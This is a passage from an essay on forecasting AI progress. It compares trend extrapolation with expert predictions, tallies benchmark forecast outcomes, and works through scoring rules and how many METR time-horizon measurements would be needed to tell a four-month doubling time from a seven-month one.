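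The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Lifland's median had been about 2030. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given this much acceleration a probability of about 4%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also cites the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

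AI 2027 can overestimate the pace of benchmark progress and also underestimate how much AI speeds up research, because these are different quantities. However, the evidence for the speed-up comes mainly from METR's heavily redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". If a forecast date moves several years later and then several years earlier within twelve months, the forecast should include a range at least several years wide.

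### Experts who expected less

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores up to 2025. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. It reached 50% in June 2022, about three years early. On the MMLU exam they expected 57% for 2022, and the best model scored 68%. Their forecast was too high for image classifiers tested on deliberately altered pictures, where they expected 70% and the result was 67%.

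The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert judgement, found a similar pattern. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records on other questions, gave it a 2.3% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In 2026 it concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

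Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
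| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

For all five, the median forecast was closer than an assumption of no change. But the same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

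An older forecast by Cotra shows how one bad input can spoil a careful calculation. In 2020 she used trends in spending, the price of computing and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when AI might transform the world. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she was close on the first two, but she expected efficiency to improve by 30% a year and it improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates give factors of 3.7 and 243. Her efficiency estimate, which she had named as her least certain input, relied mainly on one study of an image-recognition task, where progress was much slower than at the frontier.

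Other records are harder to interpret. State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts for the year ahead. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years, though the essay's author also worked on AI 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* extended trend lines to human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* treats that claim as unresolved, but judges that he was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead.

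### Short forecasts and long ones

Over the past two or three years, people who extrapolated AI trends have usually made more accurate forecasts than experts who expected a slowdown. This is good evidence that progress was not about to stall. It is much weaker evidence that growth will stay steady until 2031, because other growth curves look similar at first.

One important rival is the damped trend, in which growth in each period is a fixed fraction φ of growth in the period before. If the quantity doubled g times last year, the number of doublings over the next n years is:

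g × (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)

Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced this method in 1985. In later forecasting competitions on thousands of business and economic series, damped trends generally beat undamped ones over longer periods. The table compares the damped trend with three other baselines for a time horizon that has recently doubled every four months.

| Baseline | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
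|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth at the recent pace | 8 times | 64 times | 33,000 times |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 5.3 times | 20 times | 270 times |
| S-curve, now at 10% of its ceiling | 4.7 times | 8.8 times | 10 times |
| Random walk with the average drift since 2019 (median) | 3.3 times | 11 times | 380 times |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and more than 3,000 after five. Suppose someone thinks constant growth and the S-curve are equally likely. If the first year brings sixfold growth, which is about midway between the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the odds hardly change, even though both forecasts were more accurate than that of an expert who expected growth to stop.

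In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in their one-year predictions, with no statistically significant difference.

Long forecasts have also had far fewer tests. METR's series covers seven years, which is enough for seven separate one-year forecasts but only one five-year forecast. In the hindcasts of technology costs, researchers could compensate by using more than fifty technologies. Progress on different AI benchmarks is less independent, because it comes from the same few companies and models.

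### Fixing the test in advance

A fair test starts with a written description of the measure. For the time horizon, that includes the tasks, the success rate, the software that runs the model, the program that fits the curve and the rule for which models count. If METR replaces its tasks again, it should test several older models on both sets, so that forecasters can convert the old predictions.

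The scoring rule also has to be set in advance. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For an 80% interval, one proper rule adds the width of the interval to ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. If width and distance are measured in doublings, a forecaster who predicts 4 to 16 hours scores 2 if the answer is 8 hours, but 12 if it is 32 hours. A forecaster who predicts 2 to 64 hours scores 5 in both cases. Scoring only the medians would miss this difference, since the intervals are centred close together, at 8 and about 11 hours.

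Forecast intervals also need to cover the main sources of uncertainty. The 80% interval that Kwa and colleagues calculated for month-long tasks is only about two years wide, but they say it leaves out most of the uncertainty, such as whether the trend will change. Even when intervals include all the uncertainty, a few outcomes cannot show whether a forecaster is overconfident. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

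Vague probabilities cannot be scored. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or someone would overthrow the government (quoted in Mother Jones). His warning may be worth heeding, but no outcome could show that his probability was too high or too low. The 2025 survey collected numerical probabilities. Its median respondent gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for model autonomy, respectively. OpenAI raised all three, so the average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

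The test should use tasks that developers have not trained their models on. Some respondents to the same survey expected rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies assign staff to raise their scores on it. METR could write many long tasks now, keep them secret and draw a random sample for each new model. Testing old and new models on the same sample would help show whether the tasks had become easier or harder.

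Forecasters should also state what conditions would make their forecast lapse. For example, a prediction of a four-month doubling might lapse if the three leading companies all stop training their strongest models for more than three months, or if the largest training run grows less than twofold in a year. Outsiders must be able to check these conditions, which is difficult while companies keep their training compute secret. A lapsed forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure, so a forecaster whose forecasts often lapse has passed few tests.

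A forecast can be correct even if the explanation behind it is wrong. To test whether compute drives the trend, researchers need cases where compute grew at different rates. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, a company whose compute doubles twice as often should see its horizon double twice as often. The comparison is imperfect because companies also learn from each other's models and hire each other's staff.

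The longest time horizon METR measured for an AI model grew about fivefold during 2025. AI Futures Project guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that nobody conducted a substantially larger training run that year than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February. If the guess is right, an increase in the size of the largest run cannot explain the growth. Other possible explanations are reinforcement learning, better methods and the compute that models use while answering.

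### How many models would settle it

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to keep doubling about every four months, while *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to doubling every seven months. After 12 months, these forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4, or 1.29 doublings. METR's interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of 6.5. If it is a 95% interval with equal error on both sides, it extends 1.35 doublings each way. An interval that wide would include the seven-month forecast even if a model landed exactly on the four-month one, so a result from one more model cannot distinguish between them.

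Several models together can. Suppose that METR tests n models at regular intervals over T months, and that each misses the trend by a typical error of s doublings. The standard error of the estimated growth rate, in doublings per month, is:

(s/T) × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

The two forecasts differ by 1/4 − 1/7, or 0.107 doublings per month. A common standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A test that meets this standard needs a standard error of at most 0.107/2.8, or 0.038 doublings per month.

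For Mythos Preview, the measurement error is 2.69/3.92, or about 0.69 doublings. Models' real abilities also fall above or below the trend at release, and the last two columns assume a typical scatter of half a doubling from this.

| Length of test | Models needed, measurement error only | With real scatter between models | With real scatter and METR's interval cut to a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
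| 12 months | 25 | 40 | 22 |
| 18 months | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| 24 months | 5 | 8 | 2 |

METR has recently measured six or seven leading models a year. At that rate, the test would take a little under two years with present methods, or about 18 months with the narrower interval. Waiting helps more than testing extra models, because the two lines keep moving apart. Measurements from 2025 and early 2026 already fit the faster pace better, but the test is whether that pace will continue.

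The calculation treats the errors of different models as independent, but the models share much of their error. Shared error that changes every horizon by the same percentage does not affect the growth rate, so the real test could take less time than calculated. However, errors on the longest tasks mainly affect the newest models and would change the slope of the trend line. The estimates also assume that METR can find enough tasks longer than those it uses now.

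A bigger problem is that growth itself may vary from year to year, as in the random walk model of technology costs. Even perfect measurements of many models would then show only how fast AI improved during the test. Telling a long-run doubling time of four months from one of seven would take about seven months of perfect measurements if yearly variation were as small as that of transistor costs, and nearly seven years if it were as large as that of DNA sequencing costs.

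Detecting a ceiling can take longer still. If the time horizon is now at 10% of its ceiling, an S-curve falls behind an exponential that doubles every four months by 0.8 doublings after one year and 2.9 after two. If the time horizon is at 1% of its ceiling, the gap after two years is only 0.7 doublings, which is too small to detect from a single model.
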